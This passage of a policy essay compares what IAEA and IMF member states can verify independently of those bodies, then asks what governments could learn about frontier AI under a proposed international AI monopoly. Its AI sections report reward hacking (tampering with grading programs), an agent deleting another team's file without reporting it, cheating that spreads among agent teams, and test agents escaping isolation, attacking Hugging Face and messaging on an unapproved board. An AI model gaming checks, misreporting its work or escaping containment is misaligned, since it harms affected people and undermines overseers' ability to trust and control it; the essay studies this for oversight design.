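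The secretariat was right, and members could confirm it. Confirming its broader conclusion, that Iraq had no weapons programme, took about eighteen months and a military occupation, because the absence of a programme is much harder to check than a forged letter. Good sources inside a government also don't guarantee good judgement by its leaders, since US leaders had access to the Energy Department's view before the war. And one success is weak evidence of how often the secretariat is right, particularly as it had been badly wrong about Iraq before 1991.

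### Iran since June 2025

The IAEA's information advantage over its members depends largely on access, which it can lose suddenly. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report of 13 November 2026, in which the agency told members it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats told Reuters they believed the plant was in the Isfahan tunnels, where the private institute in Washington had also placed it. On this question the IAEA was relying on much the same evidence as everyone else.

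Iran and the IAEA agreed in September 2025 on a way to resume inspections at the bombed sites. After the IAEA's Board passed a resolution on Iran that November, Iran declared the agreement terminated, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Inspectors could still visit undamaged facilities until February 2026, when a new war stopped all the agency's field work in the country. By June, the agency had made one routine inspection, at the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

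A deal between the United States and Iran brought little change. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* reported that Grossi believed the deal required access for inspectors, while Tehran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final agreement. In September Iran rejected routine inspections as "irrational" under continuous aggression, according to *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster.

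*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that little had changed by 19 November. Grossi told the Board that the only inspections in the past quarter had been at Bushehr. Iran had still not explained what had happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. The IAEA (2025) had earlier told its Board about a letter reminding Iran that the agency aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of such material within a month. By November, the agency had been unable to check for seventeen months.

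The governments that bombed the Iranian sites may well know more than the IAEA about what survived, but most member states cannot tell whether they do. According to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog says it has been unable to inspect Iranian facilities* (2026), which carried an Associated Press report, the IAEA acknowledged to members in June that it could give no information on the stockpile's size, composition or whereabouts. In the previous section's formula, the precision of the agency's report on this question had fallen close to zero. The AI body would not have this particular weakness, because nobody could shut it out of its own laboratories.

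### What the IAEA knows that its members do not

When a country cooperates, the IAEA secretariat knows more about its declared plants than almost any other government does, including some things that even the strongest member states do not know. Its inspectors can take samples to find out how far a plant has enriched its uranium, which satellite photographs of the roof cannot show. An intelligence service might get the same information from an agent inside one plant, but hardly at 1,300 facilities, most of which it has no particular reason to suspect.

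The IAEA also has records that let it compare this year's stock with last year's and trace the difference through receipts, seals and camera footage, whereas a spy's report might describe a single visit. These records are hard to rebuild once they have a gap. If inspectors return to Isfahan, they will have to work out what happened to the uranium while they were away, relying mainly on information from Iran.

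The last advantage is the agency's standing with members that have no laboratory or intelligence service. Bolivia and Ghana, for example, take part in an IAEA scheme that strengthens national nuclear authorities, and in the year to June 2025 the agency trained more than 358 experts from 147 states. This helps small members understand safeguards reports, though experts trained by the IAEA may also share its blind spots. In disputes over distant countries, such members can often choose between the IAEA's account and that of a large power with an interest in the outcome. Many understandably prefer the inspectors' account, since in 2003 the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, while the United States claimed that it had.

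## What member states know about economies without the IMF

An economy is much harder to hide than a stockpile of uranium. Shoppers see prices, foreign banks know what they have lent, and customs officers in the importing country also record most exports. A government that doubts an IMF report can therefore usually check other evidence. Whether that evidence helps depends on the question and on whether it comes from the same source as the IMF's figures.

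### The figures a member supplies

A surveillance report begins with data from the government under review. Article VIII, Section 5 of the IMF's Articles lists the minimum, which includes foreign currency reserves, trade, national income and prices. The Executive Board can add to the list. According to the IMF's instructions for staff, *Data Provision to the Fund for Surveillance Purposes* (2026), a member must give the most accurate figures it can, and its own secrecy laws do not excuse it. But a member that lacks the capacity to produce a figure breaks no obligation, and the IMF gives it the benefit of any doubt. A government also does not have to supply detail that would reveal the affairs of a person or company. Similarly, under the U.S. Code's *22 USC 286f*, the President may compel anyone to provide data for an IMF request but may not pass it on in a form that discloses anyone's affairs.

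Members also decide what data they must report to the IMF. When staff proposed in 2022 that every central bank should report its trading in currency markets, many directors had reservations, and most noted that such data can be market sensitive, according to the IMF's *The Acting Chair's Summing Up* (2022). The Board agreed only in April 2024, after staff narrowed the proposal.

Most of the required figures are public. A government can meet its obligation by publishing them online or giving them to another official body that shares them with the IMF, such as Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The table shows who could check some common claims.

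| Claim about a country | Who keeps the original records | Who else could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | Statistics office | Retailers, provincial governments, private economists |
| Exports | Customs service | Customs services of the buying countries |
| Government debt | Finance ministry | Lenders, rating agencies and, for many poorer borrowers, the World Bank |
| Banks' foreign borrowing | Central bank | The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, which collects lending figures from other central banks |
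| Quality of banks' loans | Bank supervisor | Almost nobody, in any detail |

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Behind the Scenes with Data at the IMF* (2016) is the most thorough account of how good these figures are. Drawing on surveys of IMF staff, national officials and outside users of the data, it concludes that the IMF could generally rely on a large amount of data of acceptable quality, and that supply had improved a great deal. Yet almost 60 per cent of the staff who responded reported deficiencies in the data for the country they mainly worked on. They most often cited a lack of money or skilled people. Close to 20 per cent mentioned governments that were unwilling to share data, and 10 per cent blamed deliberate manipulation.

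Those percentages reflect staff impressions, which could be wrong, but some governments have certainly given the IMF false figures. Between 2000 and March 2015 the IMF recorded 62 cases of misreporting by countries in its lending programmes, compared with nine in the previous fifteen years, though some of the rise may come from better detection. Jordan reported growth of about 5 per cent a year in 1996 and 1997, when the true rate was about 1 per cent. In 1998, days before the Board was due to consider a loan to Ukraine, it emerged that the country could not readily use almost $700 million of its reported reserves, which left it with less than $300 million in usable reserves.

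The evaluators thought it highly likely that many other errors had gone undetected, and that the IMF could not have found most of them unless the country had admitted them. Even a good statistics office makes mistakes that nobody outside notices. Australia's, which has an excellent reputation, admitted that it had misjudged employment in 2010 and 2011, when the central bank raised interest rates and then cut them.

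Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, reported in 2004 that the Greek government had misreported its deficit and debt since at least 1997. IMF staff continued to describe the country's data as adequate for surveillance, though in need of strengthening. In late 2009 a new government disclosed that the figures were badly wrong, and revisions raised the 2009 deficit from a forecast 3.7 per cent of national income to 15.4 per cent. EU governments that had read Eurostat's report had more reason to doubt Greek figures than a reader who relied on the IMF.

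### From the visit to the published report

IMF staff usually visit each country once a year to ask about its economic figures and the government's plans. Before the 2024 report on Oman, they met more than 20 public and private bodies, including the central bank, the finance ministry and the tax authority, according to the Times of Oman's *IMF Executive Board concludes 2024 Article IV consultation with Oman* (2025). Other governments do not attend these meetings, so they have to rely on the staff's account.

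Back in Washington, the staff check whether a country's figures are consistent. A government's deficit has to equal the money raised to cover it, so if a finance ministry reports a deficit of 4 billion while its debt rises by 10 billion, the staff need an explanation for the other 6 billion. A fall in the currency might explain it, or the government might be spending money outside its budget. The evaluators thought that using such checks more thoroughly on Greece should have given staff some idea of what was going on. An economist in another finance ministry could do the same checks from published accounts.

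When a country's figures fail these tests or do not exist, IMF staff often make their own estimates. They did so in about half of the countries where survey respondents reported deficient data. Outsiders can check these estimates only if staff explain how they made them. The evaluators criticised the IMF for lagging behind comparable organisations in opening up its working data. Under the 2026 instructions, staff must disclose any estimate that differs from official figures and explain how they made it.

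Governments under IMF review know more than the IMF about the health of their banks. The IMF's Articles of Agreement do not allow it to demand data on individual banks, and advanced economies are the least likely to share their supervisors' records voluntarily. Almost 90 per cent of the IMF's financial specialists said data problems had hindered their stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a crisis. National officials told evaluators that bank supervisors trust other supervisors most, followed by central banks, the Bank for International Settlements and then the IMF.

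The staff's report then goes to the Executive Board, whose directors rely mainly on the staff's analysis. They may ask for the underlying data, but the IMF's *Review of Data Provision to the Fund for Surveillance Purposes* (2024) describes such requests as "very rare in practice". The Board does not always meet to discuss a report. According to the IMF, it endorsed the 2024 appraisal of Iceland without a meeting. Senior staff told the evaluators that directors sometimes ignored poor data to protect one another or for political reasons. Some errors survived for years because nobody was reading closely. From 2008 until 2014, the statistical appendix to each report on the United States repeated the same sentence about improvements made in June 2007.

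IMF staff often rated countries' data more favourably in these appendices than in private. They formally reported data as inadequate in only 46 per cent of the cases where they thought so. In 2012 they gave the lowest grade to 12 per cent of countries, while 59 per cent of the staff who led country visits said that important deficiencies had hampered their work. The evaluators' explanations included that staff feared damaging relations with governments, particularly powerful ones, and that calling the data inadequate would cast doubt on the report itself. The later review found that more than 85 per cent of countries still had one of the top two grades in 2022.

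The IMF has since replaced its three grades with four and told staff to justify them in the main report. In 2025 it gave India's national accounts the second-lowest grade, partly because they used an outdated base year, as Scroll.in's *India's GDP, other national accounts data given 'C' grade by IMF* reported. That was the second such grade in a row. India is one of the IMF's larger members, so the low grade may mean the new system has made staff franker. But the base year was public, so any economist could have made the same criticism.

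Most reports are eventually public, although a government can ask the IMF to remove material that might move markets. Outside readers tend to trust the figures too much. Between 77 and 83 per cent of data users surveyed, depending on the publication, thought the IMF monitored and endorsed the quality of its data, although much of it comes straight from governments.

### Argentina's inflation figures

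The best-known case of outsiders catching a false official figure began in January 2007, when Argentina's government replaced the people who produced its consumer price index. *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021) reports that the government had earlier tried to find out which shops the statisticians sampled. The government benefited from low inflation figures, which made poverty look lower and growth higher and reduced what it owed on inflation-linked bonds.

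Argentina's statistics office held the raw data, but anyone could see prices in the shops. Several provincial governments and private firms produced their own indices, all showing much higher inflation than the official one. For *Online and official price indexes*, the economist Alberto Cavallo collected the prices that large supermarkets posted on their websites in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, and combined them with the official weights for each type of product. His indices came close to the official ones in every country except Argentina, where they showed average inflation of 20.1 per cent a year between 2007 and 2011, against an official 8.5 per cent. Over three and a half years, those rates would raise prices by about 90 per cent and 33 per cent respectively.

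The results from the four other countries make the study convincing, because if supermarket websites had been a poor guide to inflation, the method should have failed there as well. Cavallo and his colleagues could also collect prices from abroad, which was a practical advantage when the government began in 2011 to fine local economists and press them to stop collecting prices, according to VoxEU's *Billion Prices Project*.

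The IMF was much slower. It had no right to send its own staff into Argentina's shops, and inaccurate data are harder to prove than missing data, so it proceeded cautiously. The Board found Argentina in breach of its obligations in July 2011, four and a half years after the change of staff, and issued a statement of concern in September 2012. On 1 February 2013 the IMF (2013) announced a declaration of censure because Argentina had not made enough progress. This was the first time the IMF had censured a member, according to Gulf News' *IMF censures Argentina over poor economic data*.

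The IMF could next have barred Argentina from borrowing, then suspended its votes and finally expelled it. The Bangkok Post's *Argentina to launch new inflation data method* reported that Argentina's economy minister called the decision a "double standard" and said officials were already preparing a new index. Argentina introduced one in early 2014, but the IMF was still not satisfied. The manipulation ended when a new government took office in December 2015, and the IMF lifted the censure in November 2016. So Argentina's voters probably deserve most of the credit, though the IMF's pressure may have helped.

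Argentina had signed up to the IMF's standard for publishing data, and the IMF's annual reports on its compliance would have misled anyone who relied on them. From 2012 to 2014, they still recorded that Argentina met the requirements on integrity, and they mentioned the censure in a footnote. Under the 2026 instructions, a suspected breach should normally lead to a formal letter from the Managing Director within about twelve months, which would have saved several years in this case.

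### Whether the IMF's forecasts are better

The IMF's forecasts are easier to evaluate than its judgements of data, because the outcome is usually known within a year or two. Its main competitors in forecasting are the OECD, which has mostly rich members and a large economics staff, and private forecasters at banks and consultancies. In 2007 the economist Allan Timmermann compared the IMF's forecasts for a large group of countries with the averages of private forecasts published by the firm Consensus Economics, and found that the two performed about equally well.

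*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, a 2018 study by Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani, reached a similar result using growth forecasts for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. Private and official forecasts were nearly identical, and both missed the scale of recessions until the recession year was almost over. Loungani worked at the IMF, which makes the unflattering finding more credible.

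The IMF's information advantage on forecasts is therefore small for the countries that private firms cover. A member that lost access to the IMF's growth forecast could use the private average and do about as well. But the private average is also a poor check on the IMF. If the errors of the two forecasts had a correlation of 0.9, they would be worth only 1.05 independent forecasts by the formula for related sources. Forecasters read one another's work and use the same official data, so their agreement before a recession should not be very reassuring.

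The evaluators concluded that a lack of data did not explain why the IMF missed the 2008 financial crisis. Figures available in 2006 pointed to high risk in the United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland. The IMF largely ignored them and shared the optimism of American and British officials, who had access to more data than it did. Members with plenty of their own evidence did no better, because they interpreted it the same way.

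There is also some evidence that IMF forecasts are politically biased. *The political economy of IMF forecasts* (Axel Dreher, Silvia Marchesi and James Vreeland, 2008) examined forecasts for 157 countries from 1999 to 2005. Countries that voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly received lower inflation forecasts. So did countries with fixed exchange rates, where a forecast of high inflation might unsettle markets. Forecasts were also biased for countries that owed the IMF a lot of money, which is consistent with the IMF wanting its loans to look sound.

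Seven years is a short period, and countries that vote with the United States may differ from others in unmeasured ways. In a 2014 report on forecasting, the IMF's evaluators found no clear bias in forecasts for most borrowers, but those for a few very large, prominent loans tended to be too optimistic. Academics could detect these biases because the IMF publishes its forecasts, which can be compared with what later happened. A finance ministry that knows about the biases can correct for them by putting the least trust in forecasts for countries to which the IMF has lent heavily.

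### Whether expertise gives the staff power

If other economists can do most of the IMF's work equally well, its staff might seem to have little room to act on their own. Several scholars disagree. Barnett and Finnemore (2004), in *Rules for the World*, argue that the IMF used its expertise to expand its role in national economies. A large part of their story concerns a model that the IMF economist Jacques Polak developed in the 1950s. A country's banking system, including its central bank, holds two main kinds of asset, foreign reserves and loans made at home, and its main liability is the public's money. It follows that

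change in reserves = change in money − change in domestic credit.

If people want to hold 50 million more in cash and deposits and banks expand lending by 80 million, reserves fall by 30 million. A country running out of reserves could stop the loss by limiting credit, so the IMF had a reason to put credit limits in its loan agreements, although credit policy had previously looked like a domestic matter. The model needed only banking and trade data, which even poor countries could usually supply. When loans failed to solve a country's problems, IMF staff tended to conclude that they had to look at more of its economy, and the loan conditions multiplied.

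The political scientist Lisa Martin made a related argument in a 2006 chapter on conditionality, the policy promises a borrower makes in return for a loan. She distinguished the authority members formally delegate to the staff from the autonomy staff have in practice. Staff negotiate with the borrower and bring the Board a finished programme to accept or reject. The directors do not take part in the negotiations, so they cannot easily tell whether the borrower would have agreed to tougher terms or could have managed with easier ones.

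These are two different sources of influence. Polak published his model, and Latin American economists argued with its assumptions for decades, so the staff's power came from their standing as experts and from the borrower's need for money. The staff Martin describes have information that the Board lacks. A member could respond to the first source of influence by hiring economists, but to the second only by getting closer to the negotiations.

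Randall Stone, another political scientist, replied in effect that large shareholders do that when they care enough. His 2011 book *Controlling Institutions* argues that the United States leaves ordinary business to the staff and intervenes informally when a borrower matters to it strategically. In his statistical work, countries important to the United States tended to get easier treatment. During South Korea's crisis in 1997, the US Treasury sent a senior official to Seoul while IMF staff were negotiating there. The evaluators' finding that staff were reluctant to criticise powerful countries' data is also consistent with his argument.

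I think these accounts are mostly compatible.

 

IMF staff have the most freedom over loans that no large member is watching, and the least over the few that worry a major government. A government also needs information to know when to intervene. The US Treasury has its own economists, embassies and contacts with banks, so it does not rely on the IMF to learn about a crisis. A large member of the AI body might have the same informal influence over the staff but not know when to use it.

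### Where the IMF does know more

Confidential talks give the IMF its clearest advantage over members that take no part in them. A central bank may tell staff how much foreign currency it has sold to support its exchange rate, and the IMF is not allowed to share this without the country's consent. Staff may also restrict the information to the few colleagues who need it. Another government could estimate the sales from published reserves figures, but a central bank can also intervene through contracts that do not immediately show up in them.

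The IMF's information advantage depends on how candid officials are with it. Some governments, mainly those of large emerging economies, were reluctant to raise sensitive issues and feared that "any candor can be used against you", according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Key Data-Related Findings in Selected IEO Evaluations and IMF Policy Reviews*. About 40 per cent of the officials who supplied data from Asia and from Middle Eastern oil exporters were worried about confidentiality. If the IMF published everything, its work would be easier to check, but officials would probably tell it less.

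The IMF can also compare nearly all the world's economies, whereas the OECD concentrates on its own members and few finance ministries have specialists on more than a few dozen countries. Staff who have watched many banking crises may recognise the start of another. But the comparisons are less exact than they look. The evaluators found nine definitions of the government deficit in 48 IMF lending programmes, not counting differences in accounting method. Canada's public debt was 38 per cent of national income on a narrow definition and 104 per cent on a broad one. Almost 90 per cent of outside users believed IMF data were comparable across countries, but the staff who made the comparisons named the lack of comparability as their main problem.

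The IMF's information advantage is largest over members with few economists. A small island state may have no specialist on the countries that buy its exports, and private forecasters may ignore its own economy. One director on the IMF's Executive Board may represent a dozen or more such countries. For these governments, the IMF's report can be the only detailed outside assessment, although the World Bank and regional development banks often produce something similar.

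The IMF has narrowed this gap by training statisticians and encouraging governments to publish data. By January 2024, 55 low-income, small or fragile states had begun to release key economic data on a fixed timetable, making them available to banks, academics and neighbouring governments. Like the IAEA's training, this help can pass on the organisation's blind spots. Over 25 years, the IMF sent China close to 160 missions to advise on its statistics. China has enough economists to question that advice, but a country with only a handful of statisticians may not be able to.

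## What members could learn about frontier AI without the AI body

A government that joined the AI body today would start with plenty of outside evidence about frontier AI. Several companies build competing systems, anyone can download slightly weaker ones, users complain in public, and some employees resign and explain why. But most of this evidence comes from the industry that the treaty would close, whereas Argentina's supermarkets kept posting their prices whatever the statistics office did.

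The AI body might well claim that its newest system, working alone on ordinary office tasks, cheats in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. Cheating here means what researchers call reward hacking, or getting credit for a task without doing it properly, for example by tampering with the program that marks the work. The claim is specific enough to be proved wrong, and the body would benefit from a low figure, so a member would want to know who else could produce evidence.

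### Rival developers

The closest thing to a public answer today is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up launched in December 2026. Gray Swan ran 20 models from competing developers through the same 25 scenarios and counted how often each one cheated. The lowest rate was 0.8 per cent of runs, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest, 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and describes one of the cases. An agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

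If the AI body reported a rate of 4 per cent, a government with Gray Swan's results could compare that figure with them. Two of Anthropic's models scored 4.1 per cent, so the figure would be believable and fairly good. Four OpenAI models did better, so a lower rate is possible, and the government could ask the body why it had not achieved one.

If no other developer existed, the government could not tell whether a cheating rate of 4 per cent was good. The rate depends at least on how prone the system is to cheat and how tempting the scenarios are. Testing 20 models in 25 scenarios gives 500 results from which to estimate 45 unknowns, one for each model and each scenario. Testing one model in the same scenarios gives 25 results for 26 unknowns, so a low average could mean that the system is honest or that the scenarios offered little reason to cheat.

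An AI system's test results can depend as much on the test conditions as on the system. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate get away with it. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2 per cent of the rest. The AI body could therefore test single agents and truthfully report that they rarely cheat, while hospitals and ministries used the same agents in large teams, where cheating could spread.

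Competition also helps a government work out where a fault comes from. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to read the full record of each model's reasoning and actions during its tests and flag any step that broke the rules. The monitor may miss some cases, so AISI treats its figures as lower bounds. All five models it tested for cheating cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and when testers asked the models about the cheating afterwards, they said it was wrong less than half the time. The five came from two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that the problem is not specific to one company. If the AI body's systems cheated, members would have no second developer to compare them with, and could not easily tell whether the body had made a mistake or the whole method of building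 such systems was at fault.

Gray Swan's results have large margins of error. According to Faisal, the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers. A model that does well on one test may also do badly on another. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions planted in the material they read but were well behind on cheating. More testers and more models would reduce all these problems, but a monopoly would leave fewer of both.

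Competitors also have a commercial reason to find one another's faults. In September 2026 AI companies were discussing whether to audit each other, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. A government could learn a lot if one company's engineers reviewed another's test results, because they know where a bad result could be hidden.

If governments preserved the last commercial models, testers could still compare each new system from the AI body with them after a ban. This would work for a few years, until the new systems were doing work that the old ones could not attempt. After that, comparing how honestly the old and new systems worked would mean very little. The AI body could also compare each system with its predecessor, but it would control both.

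### Open-weight models and outside experts

Anyone may download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. A university or ministry can test the model as often as it likes without the developer's permission, and can retrain it to see what it will do without its safeguards. The best open-weight models now trail the frontier by some months, so they give a government a rough minimum for what frontier systems can do. If an open-weight model can plan an attack on a bank's network, the most advanced systems almost certainly can too.

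Open-weight models are less useful for judging how well a frontier system behaves. The four in Gray Swan's cheating test scored between 16.6 and 44.1 per cent, according to Faisal, far worse than the best closed models. A government that used them to predict the AI body's cheating rate would probably overestimate it. It also could not use them to establish the upper limit of what a frontier system can do, which is what matters for a decision about safety.

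Under a moratorium, open-weight models would fall further and further behind the frontier. If they were six months behind on the day of the ban and then improved at half the speed of the AI body's systems, they would be three years behind after five years, measured by the frontier's pace. If they stopped improving, they would be five and a half years behind. The gap would grow more slowly if the AI body advanced its systems slowly, as Hausenloy and colleagues intend. But they also want the consortium to lower the legal limit on outside training runs over time, because better algorithms will get more out of the same computing power. That would be sensible for safety, but it would shrink the set of models that outsiders could study.

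The two policies already compete for public support. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* noted open letters in July 2026 both on the importance of open-weight models and on controlling the pace of AI development. A government might reasonably sign both, but a strict monopoly would force it to choose between them.

Outside experts' knowledge would also go out of date. Someone who has trained frontier systems knows which test results look too good and which questions a developer would prefer not to answer. After the ban, people with this experience would either join the AI body or stop training such systems.

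Member governments could hire the thousands of people who would leave the former AI companies knowing how large AI systems learn, how they fail and how to test them. Members would probably be well staffed for the first few years, perhaps better than they are now, when companies outbid them for the same people.

How much this helps depends on how fast the knowledge goes out of date. In the earlier example, the organisation has an information advantage of 50 per cent over a member with excellent sources. If those sources lose half their precision every year, the advantage rises to 78 per cent after two years and 93 per cent after five. If they lose half every three years, it is 74 per cent after five. Both rates are guesses.

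Knowledge of one particular system may become outdated quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of Gray Swan's runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent, so even an expert on the first would have been a poor guide to the second. General skills, such as how to design a fair test, should last much longer. Hausenloy and colleagues also want the consortium to replace today's designs, whose inner workings nobody understands well, with new ones that are easier to interpret and have clear limits. Experience with the old designs would then become outdated quickly. But outsiders might find the new systems easier to check, if they really were easier to interpret and the AI body let outsiders examine them.

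### Staff who speak out

The people who know most about a developer's systems work for it, and some of them speak in public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, he said he had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and that both cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that others had left AI companies with similar warnings, but that this time key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that companies may be racing towards catastrophe.

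A month later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the two sides give different reasons. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

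The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator the company had brought in to investigate a security incident, and that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni was careful to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. The researchers feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

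An outsider cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages to METR. But governments learned within days that there was a serious dispute and what it was about. They could also ask the three researchers about it, who remained free to work for someone else.

Under a monopoly, a researcher who resigned or lost a job would have nowhere else to do frontier research. The consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues propose would use non-compete clauses to keep former scientists out of similar AI projects. Critics would have to give up their careers as well as their jobs, so fewer would speak out, and those who did would probably wait longer. Nobody could compare two developers from the inside, as Coxon did. Members would also lose the knowledge that spreads more slowly and quietly when people change employers.

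Coxon's complaint was largely about racing, which a monopoly is meant to end, so there might be less to complain about. International officials can also have better job protection than employees of an American company, if the treaty provides for it. It is unclear how much this matters, because a secure job makes it easier to object inside the organisation but does little for somebody who wants to tell a foreign parliament about a classified test.

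Staff testimony and leaked documents can expose a secretariat that is hiding something, because the secretariat does not control them, but they are much less useful for exposing honest mistakes. A whistleblower learned about the system from the same tests as everyone else at the AI body, so a member would still need some evidence from outside it.

### Users and victims

Members could get evidence about frontier AI from its users without relying on the AI body. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, mostly from programmers' forums. Nobody has verified the complaints. An AI classifier sorted them and rated 121 (3.4 per cent) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm.

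The types of complaint reflect what users tend to notice. The largest category, with 1,566 reports, was overeagerness, where an agent did more than its user wanted. Only 15 reports concerned backdoors, which are secret ways into a piece of software. Backdoors may be rare, but users are also less likely to notice a well-hidden one than a deleted folder, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how common backdoors are.

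Members with many users could also estimate an upper limit on how often visible failures occur. If their hospitals gave a system a million tasks and never saw a certain kind of failure, they could be about 95 per cent confident that it would occur at a rate below three per million on similar tasks. That would be strong evidence about the system's performance, but not about misuse or about a model still in the laboratory.

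Members could learn more about frontier AI on their own if the AI body released its systems. Under MacAskill's plan for Forethought, even non-members that followed the rules could buy restricted remote access, so users in many countries could compare what they found. Under MAGIC, which would release scientific results first, a member could test a new medicine but not the AI system that designed it.

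Members could also learn from the victims of AI incidents. OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find answers to the test. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack, on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI confirmed its part on 21 July, according to Faisal. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board.

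A victim outside the AI body could report an attack in the same way. But Hausenloy and colleagues want the consortium to keep its systems entirely off the internet. Isolation would make such attacks much less likely, but it would also mean that only the staff could witness 1,200 agents conspiring inside the facility.

### Computing power, electricity and intelligence

The chips and electricity that a large training run needs are hard to hide. Cloud companies already track the size of the runs they host. A grid operator knows how much power a data centre draws, and the site shows up on satellite images.

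An analyst could use these measurements to estimate roughly how large a system the AI body could have trained. Suppose each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, which is roughly right for Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022. A site drawing 1 gigawatt could run about 700,000 of them. It would need about 40 days to reach 10²⁷ operations, the limit in MacAskill's draft treaty, and about an hour to reach the 10²⁴ that Hausenloy and colleagues suggest. Newer chips do more operations with the same power, so the analyst would also have to know which chips the site used.

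If the AI body reported one 40-day training run but the site had drawn full power for 80 days, members would have reason to ask about the other 40. The body might answer that it had been running experiments or serving users, and members could not tell from the electricity bill whether this was true. The IAEA faces a similar problem when nuclear material is unaccounted for, but members would have no equivalent of its seals and samples to settle the question.

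Compute is also becoming a weaker guide to what a system can do, as Hausenloy and colleagues admit. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, a training run five years from now would be equivalent to one 32 times its size today. Members would have to learn the rate of improvement from the AI body, because nobody else would be doing research at that scale. They could not infer a system's behaviour from the size of its training run either, since two systems trained with the same amount of electricity could have cheating rates as far apart as those in Gray Swan's list.

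National intelligence services might do better, since they can recruit staff and steal documents. They could discover that the secretariat had suppressed a report, or that a member was secretly training its own system. Detecting secret training would be much like their existing work on hidden nuclear plants, where satellites and intercepted equipment orders help. Inside the AI body, they would mostly find what the staff had written down. An ability that nobody had discovered in an unreleased system would leave no physical evidence to collect, unlike nuclear material, which can leave dust that inspectors swab.

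Spying on the AI body would also carry a risk that spying on the IMF does not. An agent who can copy a safety report may also be able to copy the model weights, and anyone with the weights can run the system. The body would therefore have to treat an ally spying for information much as it would treat a thief, and members would have agreed to this in advance.

### Secrecy rules in MAGIC

Hausenloy and colleagues want the consortium to be among the most secure facilities on Earth. Its scientists would undergo strict background checks and monitoring of their private lives. Each would know only part of the research and could be imprisoned for breaking a non-disclosure agreement. The consortium would vet its research thoroughly before sharing it with other researchers, including those from signatory countries.

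There is a good argument for each of these rules. The consortium might, for example, find a way to get the same ability from a much smaller model. If it published the method, others could use it to make the largest models already in circulation far more powerful. A government that wanted the monopoly in order to prevent this could hardly object to the vetting.

But the rules would also remove several sources of information that members might otherwise have. Because the work would be divided into compartments, even a scientist willing to go to prison for leaking could describe only one part of it. To learn whether a system was safe, a member might have to find several such people in different compartments and combine their accounts. Vetting would let the consortium decide what its members may read. A member that suspected it of withholding a result for the wrong reason could not make its case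 without seeing the result.

Governments could ask for their own scientists to work inside the AI body. Hausenloy and colleagues want broad international representation, but they accept that security may require wide participation in the moratorium and narrow participation in the most advanced research. Under that arrangement, many signatories would give up their own frontier research without having any citizens working on the most advanced research. They also mention an alternative, a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. This would let members compare the laboratories, but it would weaken security somewhat.

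The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and employed about 130,000 people at its peak, has been cited as evidence that large secrets can last. It kept its secret from the public and most governments, but Soviet intelligence had sources inside it. A member that followed the AI body's rules might end up knowing less than one that broke them.

### Votes and hosting in Intelsat for AGI

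MacAskill's plan would distribute knowledge much less evenly, mainly because the United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, with votes in proportion. The eight other founding members would share 15 per cent, and countries that kept the rules would share 10 per cent. The remaining 23 per cent would be for sale in stages to other governments and to companies, which would get no votes.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major ones, such as when to deploy a system, would need two thirds of the votes. The draft treaty's list of major decisions does not include what the project must report to its members. The United States could therefore decide how much Canada or Japan was told about a test, unless the project's safety policy, which would need two thirds of the votes, covered reporting.

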